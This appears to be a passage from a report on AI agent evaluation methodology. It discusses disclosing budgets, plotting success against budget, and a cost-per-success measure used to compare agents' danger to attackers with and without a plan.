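Each rate also depends on the budget. AISI recommends that evaluators disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time so that readers can distinguish a model with low ability from one that ran out of resources. It also proposes plotting success against the budget, and is working on "minimum informative budgets", a way to check whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. If the curve is still rising when a test ends, the final score is only a lower bound.

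Irregular has suggested another measure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI found that this cost first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed because they contain a fatal error or are following a fruitless path. If the cost started to rise only at a much larger budget when the agent was given a plan, that would suggest the agent had been wasting the extra tokens through poor strategy.

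The cost per success also makes it easier to compare the value of a plan with an attacker's budget. Suppose each run costs $10. Agent A would cost an attacker $250 per success without help and about $14 with a sound plan. Agent B would still cost about $167 per success with the plan.

The rate a company should compare with its danger threshold depends on who could use the model. If skilled attackers can get access, agent A's 70% is already the relevant rate, because they can supply the plan themselves. If the concern is an agent acting alone, agent A's present rate is 4%, but better judgment could raise it to 70% before the next test.
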